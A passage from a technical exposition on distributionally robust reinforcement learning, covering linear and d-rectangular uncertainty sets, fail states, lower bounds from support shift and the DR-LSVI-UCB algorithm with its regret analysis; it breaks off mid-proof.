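The mixture gives probabilities 0.29, 0.50 and 0.21 to the states worth 4, 2 and 0. With a ball around the mixture, the adversary takes 0.29 from the best state and 0.01 from the middle one, which leaves a value of 0.49 × 2 = 0.98. The shared truncation level is 2, which is right for factor 2 but lowers factor 1's term from 1.8 to 1.4. Factor 1 has weight 0.3, so this accounts for the difference of 0.12. The d-rectangular adversary can move at most 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 out of factor 1's share of the mixture and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 out of factor 2's. With the larger ball, the adversary can take the combined 0.30 from wherever the loss is greatest.

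The table repeats the calculation for other weights on factor 1.

| Weight on factor 1 | Nominal value | d-rectangular value | Ball around the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 2.16 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

If x is the weight on factor 1, the d-rectangular value is 0.8 + x for every x. The value for the ball is 0.8 + 0.6x up to x = 1/3 and 0.6 + 1.2x beyond it. No single line fits both pieces, so a linear regression would leave an error that more data cannot remove.

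In their offline paper, Liu and Xu warn that (s,a)-rectangular sets can make the inner problem intractable when the state space is large. The difficulty is milder for a TV ball around a linear kernel with a fail state, because a learner could estimate the expression in braces for each α and maximise over α again at every state and action it meets. However, it would lose the d-number description of the Q-function that the regression algorithms rely on.

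### Why total variation suits regression

The infimum splits in the same way for any divergence, so the robust Q-function is also linear in the features under KL and chi-square balls. The choice of divergence affects how accurately a learner can estimate the weights ν_{h,i}.

With TV balls, the fitted coefficients estimate the expectations E_{μ_{h,i}⁰}[min(V, α)] directly. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the maximum over α is also within ε, so the worst-case step does not amplify the error.

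With KL balls, the regression target is exp(−V(s′)/λ), and the learner must then multiply the logarithm of the fitted coefficient by −λ to get a value. When values are near H, the true coefficient can be as small as exp(−H/λ), where an error of ε changes the result by about λ exp(H/λ) ε. If H = 10, λ = 1 and a factor leads to states worth about 9, the true coefficient is about 0.00012. An estimate that is too high by 0.001 gives a value of about 6.8 instead of 9, and one that is too low by 0.001 is negative and has no logarithm. Under TV, an error that is also a thousandth of the target's range changes the value by 0.01.

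With λ = 10 the KL error would be only about 0.025, so the error depends heavily on which λ solves the dual problem. Analyses of KL balls therefore often assume that the best λ stays above some positive constant λ_min. This assumption fails when a factor leads only to states of equal value, because the adversary gains nothing by reweighting them and the best λ is 0.

With chi-square balls, the learner needs the variance of min(V, α), which is its expected square minus the square of its expectation. Squaring a number close to H multiplies a small error in it by about 2H, and taking the square root of the variance can enlarge the error further when the variance is small. Suppose every next state is worth 9, so the true standard deviation is 0. If the learner has the expected square right but estimates the mean as 8.99, it computes a standard deviation of 0.42.

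Liu and Xu describe how such errors could compound. The estimate at step h + 1 supplies the regression targets at step h, so an error that one logarithm has already amplified goes through another. If each step multiplies the error by a factor of order exp(H), backward induction over H steps could add a term of order exp(H²) to the regret bound. For chi-square balls, they expect a factor of order H per step and H^H in total. With H = 10, exp(H²) is about 10⁴³ and H^H is 10¹⁰.

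This account describes what one method of analysis would give, and it does not show that every algorithm must suffer such errors. Blanchet and colleagues have offline bounds for d-rectangular TV and KL sets. With n trajectories and a constant c that measures how well the data cover the relevant states, their TV bound is of order d²H²/(c√n), and their KL bound is larger by a factor of exp(H/λ_min)/ρ. The exponential enters only once, not once per step. Their algorithm constructs a set of plausible nominal kernels and optimises against the worst of them, so it doesn't pass regression estimates backwards through logarithms. Liu and Xu object that this optimisation is computationally intractable.

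### What the features decide

The theory takes φ as given. Goyal and Grand-Clément obtain factors and weights by nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of transition probabilities by a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. This requires an estimate of the transition probabilities, which an online learner lacks at the start. In an option-pricing test, Liu and Xu build features by hand from 20 anchor prices spaced 3 apart, and weight each price's two nearest anchors by how close they are to it. A price of 100 gets weight 1/3 on the anchor at 98 and 2/3 on the anchor at 101. The linearity proof assumes an exact mixture, but these features only interpolate between anchors, and the distribution of next prices from 100 is not a mixture of the distributions from 98 and 101.

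The features also help determine the uncertainty set. If a designer gave the state–action pair in the worked example its own factor, d would increase and the pair's robust value would be 0.98 instead of 1.10, even with the same nominal transition and ρ. Changing the features to make learning easier therefore also changes what the policy is robust against.

An adversary confined to d factors can change where each factor leads but not the weights on the factors. Suppose a treatment puts weight 0.8 on a "recovery" factor and 0.2 on a "decline" factor, and the two factors lead to different states. After deployment, patients respond less well, so the correct weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The d-rectangular set can reproduce this shift only if the adversary moves a quarter of the recovery factor's probability to the states that decline leads to, which requires ρ ≥ 0.25. The same deterioration then enters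 the robust value of every other treatment that relies on the recovery factor, even if that treatment's effect was never in doubt. Two treatments with the same features always have the same robust Q-value, so the model cannot represent a simulator that is less reliable for one of them.

Liu and Xu note that the uncertainty level can differ across factors and steps, since each ν_{h,i} involves only its own ball. In one experiment, they set it to 0.5 for a single factor at the first step and to 0 everywhere else. A designer who knows which factor is uncertain can therefore avoid making the policy unnecessarily cautious about the others.

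### Perturbing the weights instead

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reverse the roles of weights and distributions. They assume that

P_h⁰(· | s, a) = Σ_i θ_{h,i}⁰ φ_i(· | s, a),

where the basis modes φ_1(· | s, a), …, φ_d(· | s, a) are now next-state distributions that the learner knows, and the d mixture weights θ_h⁰ are unknown. (These θ's are unrelated to the reward weights above.) The linear mixture uncertainty set contains the mixtures whose weights lie within ρ of θ_h⁰:

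U_h(s, a) = { Σ_i θ_i φ_i(· | s, a) : θ a probability vector, D(θ, θ_h⁰) ≤ ρ },

where D is TV, KL or chi-square. This suits a designer who has several candidate simulators and trusts each of them, but is unsure how to weight them.

Suppose the two distributions in the worked example are the basis modes, with weights 0.3 and 0.7 and nominal values 3 and 1.8. At a TV radius of ρ = 0.3, the adversary can move all the weight to the second mode, which lowers the value to 1.8. A larger radius lowers it no further, because the adversary cannot change the modes themselves. The d-rectangular value was 1.10, but the two radii measure different things, so this does not show that one model is better. Liu and Xu construct cases in which the smallest (s,a)-rectangular or d-rectangular set that contains a linear mixture set is strictly larger than the mixture set. They caution that the comparison isn't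 general, since their model requires knowing every basis mode at every state and action.

Their bounds cover only a fixed dataset of K trajectories from the nominal kernel. They require that the data cover what the optimal robust policy would meet under the worst case, with a constant C measuring how well, and that every next state with positive probability have at least some minimum probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap to the best robust value is then at most of order

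- dH²C/√K for TV,
- dH²C exp(H/λ_min)/(ρ√K) for KL,
- d(√ρ H³ + H²)C/√K for chi-square.

The chi-square bound is polynomial in H. This is further evidence that a factor of H^H is not inherent in chi-square balls, although the model here is different. The algorithm behind all three bounds needs an optimisation oracle and is not computationally tractable. Liu and Xu also give two tractable versions and test them in experiments, but the bounds do not apply to them.

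## Can a robust policy be learned from the training environment alone?

The offline guarantees above assume the data already cover what the robust policy would encounter under the worst kernel. An online learner has to gather such data in the training environment, and in some problems it can't, however many episodes it plays. Lu and colleagues prove this with a two-state process.

### A state that training never visits

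An episode has three steps and starts in a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step. A bad state gives no reward. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state at step 2, one of two actions leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The learner does not know which action has the higher probability. The uncertainty set is a TV ball of radius ρ ≤ q around each transition distribution.

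Backward induction gives the robust values:

- At step 3, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0.
- At step 2, the adversary moves probability ρ from the good state to the bad one. The good state is therefore worth 1 + (1 − ρ) = 2 − ρ. The bad state is worth p − ρ with the better action and q − ρ with the other.
- At step 1, the good state is worth 1 + (1 − ρ)(2 − ρ) + ρV_2(bad).

Taking the worse action in the bad state thus lowers the robust value by ρ(p − q). With ρ = 0.2, p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the value falls from 2.58 to 2.46.

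The learner cannot tell from training which action is better. Every episode stays in the good state whatever the policy, so the learner observes the same thing in both versions of the problem. If its policy takes the first action in the bad state with probability x, it errs with probability 1 − x in one version and x in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so over K episodes the expected number of errors is at least K/2 in one of the versions. The expected robust regret in that version is at least ρ(p − q)K/2, or 0.06 per episode with the numbers above.

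To make the lower bound on regret grow with the horizon, Lu and colleagues join H copies of the three-step process. At the first step of each copy, both states give a reward of 1 and lead to the good state in training, so an error in one copy does not affect the next, and the losses add up. Robust regret is therefore at least of order ρHK.

This is a simple example of support shift. With a generative model, the learner could request samples from the bad state, and a few dozen would usually reveal the better action. The difficulty remains if training can reach the bad state but rarely does. If the good state leads to it with probability 2^(−H), every state is reachable, but for H = 30 the learner needs about a billion attempts on average to see the bad state once.

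That variant contradicts an earlier claim. In 2022, Dong and colleagues proposed an online algorithm for TV uncertainty sets and claimed that its regret grows like √K if training transitions can reach every state. Liu and Xu quote its average suboptimality as √(H⁴S²A/K), up to logarithms. Lu and colleagues report that the proof misuses one of its lemmas, and He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, report essential flaws in two lemmas of a 2024 version. Even a corrected proof could not establish this bound, because the learner in the variant loses ρ(p − q)/2 per episode on average until it first sees the bad state, and that wait grows without limit as the state becomes rarer. Any bound of this form must account for how rare the states are.

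### The same obstacle with linear features

In *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and Xu (2024) adapt the example to d-rectangular linear models. They state that every algorithm's expected average suboptimality is at least of order ρH in at least one of two such models, however large K is.

Their construction has a gap because its five features take different values in the two versions of the problem. The learner knows the features, so it could tell which version it faces. Using one-hot features, one for each of the four state–action pairs, closes the gap. The features are then identical in both versions and the uncertainty set is the same as in the original example, so the argument applies unchanged.

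Linear structure helps when an unseen state shares features with states that training visits. If the bad state's feature vector were a weighted sum of vectors the learner has data on, the same weighted sum of their transition distributions would give the transitions from the bad state. In a linear model, the danger therefore comes from directions in feature space that training never reaches. The feature-coverage assumption rules out such directions.

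### What a fail state changes

We can add to the two-state example a fail state that never occurs in training. At step 2, the bad state is worth at least q − ρ = 0.1 and the fail state is worth 0, so at step 1 the adversary sends its 0.2 probability to the fail state. The starting value is then 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44, whatever the policy does in the bad state. The learner still knows nothing about the bad state, but this doesn't lower its robust value, which is now the same for every policy.

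He et al. prove the general version. With a TV ball and fail states, the worst-case kernel for a policy never makes a transition to a non-fail state more likely than under the nominal kernel. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory shows that a non-fail state the policy rarely visits in training is visited no more often in the worst case, so errors there matter little. Only fail states can become more likely, and the choice of action doesn't matter there because every action yields zero return.

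The fail state fits into the linear model at the price of one extra feature. Liu and Xu define

φ̃(s_f, a) = (1, 0, …, 0) and φ̃(s, a) = (0, φ(s, a)) for every other state s,

where s_f is the fail state. The new factor distribution puts all its probability on s_f, and its reward weight is 0. The features remain non-negative and still sum to one, so a model with 20 features becomes one with 21. The adversary can move up to ρ of each original factor to s_f, even if no factor reaches it in training. It has no reason to move probability out of the new factor, since no state is worth less than s_f.

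Adding a fictitious fail state to a problem that lacks one can change which policies are optimal. Lu and colleagues point out that the addition is harmless when ρ = 0, because nothing leads to the new state. When ρ > 0, the adversary can send transitions to it. In the example, this lowers the best robust value from 2.58 to 2.44 and makes all policies optimal, although some of them fall short by 0.12 in the original problem. A guarantee for the enlarged problem is still a valid lower bound on performance in the original, but small regret in the enlarged problem does not imply small regret in the original.

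### A weaker assumption and an equivalent adversary

Lu and colleagues need only that the optimal robust value is zero somewhere:

min over s of V_1^{⋆,ρ}(s) = 0.

They call this the vanishing minimal value assumption. Rewards are non-negative, so a state whose best robust value is 0 is worth 0 under every policy. From such a state, the worst kernel can lead only to states that are also worth 0, so the condition at step 1 also holds at every later step.

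Problems with a fail state satisfy the condition, but so do some problems without one. Lu and colleagues give an example with two steps, two states and one action. State 1 gives no reward and state 2 gives a reward of 1. State 1 leads to state 2 with probability exactly ρ in training, so it has value ρ there and is not a fail state. The adversary can reduce this probability to 0, which makes the robust value of state 1 equal to 0. The hard example violates the condition because its bad state is worth p − ρ > 0 at step 2.

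The assumption also allows a second description of the TV adversary. For any V whose minimum is 0,

inf { E_q[V] : TV(q, p) ≤ ρ } = (1 − ρ) · inf { E_q[V] : q(s′) ≤ p(s′)/(1 − ρ) for every s′ }.

On the left, the adversary moves probability ρ to a state worth 0, so only the remaining probabilities contribute to the expected value. Dividing them by 1 − ρ gives a distribution in which no next state is more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as it was before the adversary's move. In the earlier example, with next states worth 4 and 2 and ρ = 0.3, the remaining probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5. Dividing them by 0.7 gives 2/7 and 5/7, with an expected value of 18/7, and 0.7 × 18/7 = 1.8, as before.

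The set on the right is a bounded-ratio set. It contains only distributions over next states that training can reach, so the robust problem no longer involves unseen states. Over n transitions, the adversary can make a rare state up to (1 − ρ)^(−n) times as likely, but the factor (1 − ρ)^n in front of the state's value cancels this increase.

Lu and colleagues use the equivalence in the other direction to learn with bounded-ratio sets that have no fail state. The learner adds an imaginary fail state, rescales the rewards and runs the TV algorithm. This works if the discount factor γ is at most 1 − ρ, so a set that allows ratios up to 1.25 needs γ ≤ 0.8. Equivalently, γP must never exceed the nominal kernel, which is Tamar and colleagues' convergence condition apart from a strict inequality. Without discounting, nothing offsets the ratios as they multiply across transitions. An episode of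 20 steps has 19 transitions, so a limit of 1.25 per transition would allow a state to become up to 1.25¹⁹, or about 69, times as likely.

### Where failure is final

According to Lu and colleagues, Panaganti and colleagues introduced the fail state in 2022 to make offline robust learning easier to compute. Besides a robot's collapse, Liu and Xu list a patient's death and a cancer progressing during treatment as fail states. The vanishing minimal value assumption also suits tasks with sparse rewards, in which an agent may enter a state from which it can no longer reach the goal.

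In other applications, failure is final only because the model is defined that way. Lu and colleagues apply their theory to a warehouse that orders stock each period while demand varies. The state is the inventory level, which is negative when customers are waiting, and the reward is 1 minus a rescaled cost. Once the backlog passes a threshold B, the model moves to an absorbing fail state with zero reward, whereas a real warehouse would keep ordering. Lu and colleagues describe the fail state as a summary of exceptional conditions that the model does not follow any further, so the learned policy does not cover how to recover from them.

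In the warehouse example, a TV ball on transitions can also exaggerate a risk. The uncertainty is about demand, but the algorithm uses a ball around the distribution of the next inventory level, which includes shifts that no change in demand could produce. Suppose the shelves are full and even the highest possible demand would leave the backlog below the threshold. No change in the demand distribution can then cause a failure in that period, yet the adversary may still move probability ρ to the fail state. The policy remains safe against every demand shift in the set, but it may be more cautious than necessary.

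The assumption fits worst when recovery is part of the task. For a robot that can stand up after a fall, the fallen state resembles the bad state in the hard example, because only some actions get the robot back on its feet. Treating the fall as terminal makes learning possible, but the robust objective then does not reward standing up. If the simulator never produces a fall, the designer needs another source of data, such as training episodes that start from fallen positions.

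### An algorithm for finitely many states

Under the vanishing minimal value assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm OPROVI-TV learns (s,a)-rectangular TV problems with S states and A actions. Each episode has three stages:

1. Estimate the nominal transition probabilities by observed frequencies.
2. Work backwards from the last step and compute an upper and a lower estimate of each robust Q-value. Both use the TV dual with the minimum set to 0. The upper estimate adds a bonus and the lower one subtracts it.
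3. Play the policy that maximises the upper estimate, and record the transitions.

The leading term of the bonus is √(c·Var·ι/N), where N is the number of earlier visits to the state–action pair at that step, c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. Var is the estimated variance, over the next state, of the midpoint between the upper and lower value estimates. The algorithm uses the lower estimates only to compute this bonus, not to choose actions directly. It requires some state to have value 0, but it doesn't need to identify that state.

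It also caps the upper estimates at min{H, 1/ρ}. The adversary sends at least a fraction ρ of the probability to a state with zero value at every step, so the total reward is at most 1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + …, which never exceeds 1/ρ.

With high probability, the robust regret is of order √(min{H, 1/ρ}·H²SAK) up to logarithms, so for small ε the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy within about

min{H, 1/ρ}·H²SA/ε²

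episodes. At ρ = 0 this is H³SA/ε², the best possible rate for ordinary processes. For ρ > 0 it has the same form as the optimal rate for discounted problems with a generative model, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. Once the assumption removes support shift, learning from ordinary episodes appears to cost no more than learning from samples of any state on request.

As with a generative model, the bound falls as ρ grows, so robust learning becomes easier for a fixed error ε. However, the values shrink too. With H = 10 and ρ = 0.5, robust values are at most 2 instead of 10, and the bound for the same ε is a fifth of the ordinary one. Getting the same error relative to the largest possible value requires an ε a fifth as large, which makes the bound five times the ordinary one.

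### Other divergences and the supremal visitation ratio

A fail state does not help in the same way with KL or chi-square balls. These adversaries cannot reach a fail state that training never reaches, and they can make several low-valued states more likely at once, including rare states in which decisions matter. He and colleagues therefore measure directly how much more often the worst case visits a state than training does. For a policy π, let d_h^π(s) be the probability of being in state s at step h under the nominal kernel, and let q_h^π(s) be the same probability under the worst kernel for π. The supremal visitation ratio is

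C_vr = sup over π, h and s of q_h^π(s)/d_h^π(s).

It equals 1 in the ordinary problem. In the two-state example it is infinite, because the bad state has probability ρ at step 2 in the worst case and 0 in training.

ORBIT, the algorithm of He and colleagues, uses the same optimistic scheme with the dual formula for each ball and requires no fail state. The table gives the leading terms of its regret bounds for large K, up to logarithms. Here p_min is again the smallest positive nominal transition probability. For comparison, the middle column shows how much an adversary with radius 0.3 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event at a single transition.

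| Ball | A one-in-a-billion event can rise to | Regret of ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | √(C_vr S³AH⁴K) |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.019 | (1 + H√S/(ρ p_min)) · √(C_vr SAH²K) |
| Chi-square | 0.000017 | (1 + √ρ) · √(C_vr S³AH⁴K) |

Even the chi-square adversary makes the event about 17,000 times as likely, so excluding unseen states does not protect a learner from very rare ones.

The factor √C_vr arises because the learner collects data under the nominal kernel, but its errors are measured under the worst-case kernel. Its regret is at most a sum of bonuses averaged over the states visited under the worst-case kernel. The squared bonuses are inversely proportional to the number of training visits, and their average under the worst-case kernel is at most C_vr times their average under the nominal one. Taking the square root gives √C_vr.

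He et al. prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor, because for each of the three balls, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least order √(C_vr K) on some problem. Their hard problems contain a critical state that training rarely reaches but that has a constant probability in the worst case. If training visits this state in about one episode out of C_vr, K episodes give only about K/C_vr chances to compare the actions there. The remaining error is of order √(C_vr/K) per episode. In one family of problems with A actions, C_vr is 2^(2A), so the regret is at least of order 2^A √K. With 10 actions, the factor in front of √K is about 1,000.

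The upper and lower bounds agree only in their dependence on C_vr and K, so the optimal dependence on S, A and H remains open. Part of the KL bound must come from the analysis rather than the difficulty of the problem, because the factor 1/(ρ p_min) goes to infinity as ρ tends to 0, even though the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with C_vr = 1.

Either a bounded C_vr or a fail state can make the problem learnable, and neither condition implies the other. For example, if training never reaches the fail state but the worst case does, C_vr is infinite, yet OPROVI-TV still learns the problem easily. With a fail state, a larger TV radius ρ lowers the regret bound. Without one, a larger ρ lets the adversary send more probability to states the learner seldom sees, and He and colleagues note that C_vr and the bound then increase.

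Either condition is hard to check in advance, although a designer may know from the application that some failure is final. C_vr is a supremum over all policies, and its numerator depends on the worst kernel for each policy. The learner can work out these kernels only after it has learned the nominal kernel well, including at the rare states.

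## How does optimistic least-squares value iteration learn the robust policy?

Learning the robust Q-function reduces to estimating the d numbers ν_{h,i}, which depend on the nominal kernel only through expectations of truncated values. DR-LSVI-UCB estimates these expectations by regression and adds a bonus for exploration. It closely follows LSVI-UCB, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues. Liu and Xu presented DR-LSVI-UCB at AISTATS 2024, together with the first finite-sample bound for this setting.

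### The algorithm

Before each episode, the learner works backwards from step H to step 1. Let V̂_{h+1} be its current estimate of the optimal robust value function at the next step, and let τ run over the earlier episodes, with φ_τ the features of the pair visited at step h and s′_τ the state that followed. At step h, the learner does the following:

1. Form the matrix Λ_h = λI + Σ_τ φ_τ φ_τᵀ, with λ = 1.
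2. For each truncation level α, fit the truncated next values by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared length of the coefficient vector: ẑ(α) = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_τ φ_τ min(V̂_{h+1}(s′_τ), α).
3. For each coordinate i, compute ν̂_i = max over α in [0, H] of { ẑ_i(α) − ρα }.
4. Compute the bonus Γ_h(s, a) = β Σ_i φ_i(s, a) √([Λ_h⁻¹]_ii).
5. Set Q̂_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h + ν̂⟩ + Γ_h(s, a), cut off below at 0 and above at H − h + 1. At the fail state, set Q̂_h to 0.
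6. Set V̂_h(s) = max_a Q̂_h(s, a).

At step H there is no next state, so ν̂ = 0. The learner then plays the episode, taking the action with the largest Q̂_h at each state, and stores the new transitions. The table compares this procedure with LSVI-UCB.

| Line | LSVI-UCB | DR-LSVI-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Regression target | reward plus next value | next value truncated at α, for every α |
| Weights in Q̂ | the regression coefficients | θ_h + ν̂, after d maximisations |
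| Bonus | β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) | β Σ_i φ_i √([Λ⁻¹]_ii) |
| Upper limit on Q̂ | H | H − h + 1 |
| Fail state | no special treatment | value 0 |
| Action | largest Q̂ | largest Q̂ |

The regression target excludes the reward because Liu and Xu assume that the reward is known. Truncation should also apply only to the next value, since that is the only part of the return the adversary can change at this step.

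Suppose the features are one-hot, and the learner has visited a state-action pair four times. Two visits led to a state with value 4, and two led to a state with value 2. With ρ = 0.3, the objective in line 3 is (2 min(4, α) + 2 min(2, α))/5 − 0.3α, which has a maximum of 1.2 at α = 4. The exact worst case for equal probabilities is 1.8, as computed earlier. The estimate is too low because the penalty λ acts like one extra observation with value 0. After 100 visits with the same proportions, the estimate is 1.77. The bonus has to cover this bias as well as the sampling noise.

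If ρ = 0, the exact expectation never decreases as α grows, so α = H is optimal and truncation has no effect. But the fitted ẑ_i(α) can decrease, because ridge regression may give some observations negative weight. So DR-LSVI-UCB doesn't reduce exactly to LSVI-UCB even without an adversary.

### What it costs to run

Line 2 specifies a regression for every α in an interval, but the learner needs only finitely many. Each ẑ_i(α) is a weighted sum of terms min(V̂_{h+1}(s′_τ), α), so it is piecewise linear in α, and its slope changes only at the values V̂_{h+1}(s′_τ) of the stored next states. In episode k, the maximum is therefore attained at one of at most k − 1 such values or at an end of the interval. The learner can find all d maxima exactly after sorting these values once.

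Evaluating Q̂ is also cheap. The bonus is linear in φ, so before the limits in line 5 apply, Q̂_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), u⟩ with

u_i = θ_{h,i} + ν̂_i + β √([Λ_h⁻¹]_ii).

One evaluation takes about d multiplications, whereas the quadratic form in LSVI-UCB's bonus takes about d². Jin and colleagues give a total running time of order d²AHK² for LSVI-UCB, and counting the operations above gives order HK²(dA + d² + log K) for DR-LSVI-UCB. Neither running time depends on the number of states, but both grow with the square of K because the learner revisits all its stored transitions before every episode. Memory use also grows with K, because the learner must keep the features of each stored next state under every action.

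Liu and colleagues count dK maximisations over α in total. But Line 3 runs at each of the first H − 1 steps, so the algorithm as written performs d(H − 1)K of them, or 1.8 million for d = 20, H = 10 and K = 10,000. Their later algorithm needs far fewer because it rarely updates the policy.

P²MPO, the offline method of Blanchet and colleagues, instead optimises against a confidence region, the set of plausible nominal kernels mentioned earlier. It solves

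sup over π of inf over P in the region of inf over P̃ in U^ρ(P) of V_1^{π,P̃}(s_1).

The offline method is pessimistic about both which nominal kernel produced the data and how deployment will differ from that kernel. Pessimism about the data makes sense offline because the learner can't collect more data to check an overestimate. An online learner can, so DR-LSVI-UCB is optimistic about what it has not yet measured and pessimistic only about deployment.

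Liu and Xu call P²MPO intractable because, in the linear model, constructing its confidence region requires an exact supremum over a class of value functions, and evaluating a policy then requires an infimum over that region. Jin and colleagues observe that a linear kernel can have infinitely many degrees of freedom, since the factor distributions are arbitrary, and that no finite sample determines it in TV distance. LSVI-UCB needs only the expectations of the value functions it uses. The TV dual extends this advantage to the robust problem, so DR-LSVI-UCB never represents a kernel.

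### Why the bonus has d separate terms

LSVI-UCB runs one regression per step. If e = Σ_τ φ_τ ε_τ collects the noise ε_τ in the targets, its error at a pair with features φ is φᵀΛ⁻¹e, apart from the bias due to λ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|φᵀΛ⁻¹e| ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · √(eᵀΛ⁻¹e).

The bonus is β times the first factor, and β must be at least as large as the second factor. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of observations in the direction φ.

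In the robust problem, each coordinate i has its own best truncation level α_i, so ν̂_i comes from a regression with its own noise vector e(α_i). The errors no longer combine into one inner product. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to each coordinate gives

|Σ_i φ_i [Λ⁻¹e(α_i)]_i| ≤ Σ_i φ_i √([Λ⁻¹]_ii) · √(e(α_i)ᵀΛ⁻¹e(α_i)),

which is where the d terms come from. With one-hot features, the robust bonus equals that of LSVI-UCB for the same β. For other features it can be much larger. Suppose d = 2 and the learner has visited pairs with features (1/2, 1/2) 100 times and no others. At another such pair, LSVI-UCB's bonus is about 0.10β and the robust one about 0.71β. More visits would send the first to 0, but the second would never fall below 0.70β.

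The difference reflects something the learner doesn't know. Suppose the 100 visits led equally often to states worth 4 and 0, so the expected next value is close to 2. Each factor may lead to either state with probability 1/2, or factor 1 may always lead to the state worth 4 and factor 2 always to the state worth 0. With ρ = 0.3, the robust value is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.4 in the second. Both cases produce the same distribution of data at this pair, so the learner can tell them apart only by visiting pairs with other features.

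### How large β must be

Liu and Xu set β = c·dH√ι, where c is an absolute constant, ι = log(3dKH/p), and p is the allowed probability of failure. The factor H comes from the range of the regression targets. If V̂_{h+1} and α were fixed before the data arrived, a standard inequality for weighted sums of noise would bound √(eᵀΛ⁻¹e) by a term of order H√d, up to logarithmic factors.

The learner computes V̂_{h+1} from the same episodes that supply the next states s′_τ, so errors in V̂_{h+1} may be correlated with those states. It also chooses each truncation level α_i after seeing the data. The noise bound must therefore hold simultaneously for every truncation level and every value function the algorithm could produce. The proof covers both families with finite grids, so that every member is within a small ε of a grid point, and applies a union bound. This adds the logarithm of the number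 of grid points, multiplied by H², to the bound on eᵀΛ⁻¹e.

Only 3H/ε points are needed to cover the truncation levels in [0, H], but the value functions need a larger grid. Liu and Xu parametrise them, as Jin and colleagues do, by d weights and a d × d matrix for the bonus, so the logarithm of the size of the grid is of order d². This gives eᵀΛ⁻¹e ≤ C·d²H² up to logarithms, so β is of order dH.

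The LSVI-UCB bonus depends on every entry of Λ⁻¹ through φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, but the robust bonus uses only the diagonal, which the vector u above already contains. A grid over the d entries of u is therefore enough, and the logarithm of its size is only of order d. The rest of the argument then holds with β of order √d·H, which makes every bonus about 4.5 times smaller for d = 20. Liu and Xu leave open whether a finer analysis could remove an extra √d from their final rate, and this counting argument removes it. Only the value of β changes in the algorithm.

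### From optimism to a bound on the shortfall

The proof has four steps: a concentration bound, optimism by induction, a recursion for the learner's overestimate, and a sum over episodes.

The concentration bound just described gives control of the error in one backup. Two maxima over α differ by no more than the largest difference between their objectives at a common α. Hence, with probability at least 1 − p/3, at every non-fail state and every step and episode,

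| ⟨φ(s, a), ν̂⟩ − inf_q E_q[V̂_{h+1}] | ≤ Γ_h(s, a),

where q ranges over the uncertainty set at (s, a). The comparison is with the exact worst case for the learner's own V̂_{h+1}, which may still be far from the true value function.

Optimism follows by backward induction. Suppose V̂_{h+1} is at least V_{h+1}^{⋆,ρ} at every state. Raising a function everywhere can't lower its worst-case expectation, so the exact backup of V̂_{h+1} is at least Q_h^{⋆,ρ}. The regression estimate falls short of that backup by at most Γ_h, so adding Γ_h makes it at least Q_h^{⋆,ρ}. Capping the result at H − h + 1 preserves the inequality, because no policy can earn more than that from step h onwards. Therefore Q̂_h ≥ Q_h^{⋆,ρ}, and V̂_h ≥ V_h^{⋆,ρ}.

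This reduces the problem to bounding the overestimate. Let π be the policy played in an episode and δ_h = V̂_h(s_h) − V_h^{π,ρ}(s_h) the overestimate at the state visited at step h. By optimism, the episode's shortfall V_1^{⋆,ρ}(s_1) − V_1^{π,ρ}(s_1) is at most δ_1. The one-step error bound gives

δ_h ≤ inf_q E_q[V̂_{h+1}] − inf_q E_q[V_{h+1}^{π,ρ}] + 2Γ_h(s_h, a_h),

with one Γ_h for the estimation error and one for the bonus that the algorithm added.

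The recursion now has to deal with a difference between two worst cases, while the learner only ever sees next states drawn from the nominal kernel. Write V for V̂_{h+1} and W for V_{h+1}^{π,ρ}, so that V ≥ W. For one factor with nominal distribution μ,

max_α { E_μ[min(V, α)] − ρα } − max_α { E_μ[min(W, α)] − ρα }

≤ max_α E_μ[min(V, α) − min(W, α)]

≤ E_μ[V − W].

The first inequality holds because the best α for V can also be used for W, and the penalty ρα then cancels. The second holds because capping two numbers at the same level can't widen the gap between them. Averaging over the factors with weights φ_i(s_h, a_h) bounds the difference between the worst cases by the expectation of V − W under P_h⁰(· | s_h, a_h), the distribution of the next state in training.

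In the running example, suppose the true values are 4 and 2, but the learner estimates them as 5 and 3. With ρ = 0.3, the worst-case expectation is 1.8 under the true values and 2.5 under the estimates, a difference of 0.7, while the nominal expectations differ by 1. If the learner overestimates only the lower value, with estimates of 4 and 3, both differences are 0.5, so the inequality can't be tightened in general.

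For other uncertainty sets, the natural bound is E_q[V − W], where q is the worst distribution for W. This is why ORBIT's regret depends on the supremal visitation ratio. With a TV ball and a fail state, only the fail state can become more likely than in training. Since V and W are both 0 there, the bound can use the expectation under the nominal distribution instead.

The argument fails if the learner's value for the fail state is wrong. Suppose its values of 4 and 2 for the other states are correct, but it assigns 1 to a fail state that training never reaches. Its worst-case value is then 2.1 instead of 1.8, although the nominal expectation of the error is 0, and more data would not correct the error. Line 5 therefore explicitly sets the fail state's value to 0. Without a fail state, the dual contains the minimum of the value function, and the bound has an extra term ρ(min V − min W). In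 the hard two-state example, this term involves the value of the unvisited state, so it need not shrink however long training lasts.

It remains to add up the errors. Let ζ_{h+1} be the difference between E[V − W] under the nominal kernel and δ_{h+1}, its value at the state that actually occurred. The recursion becomes

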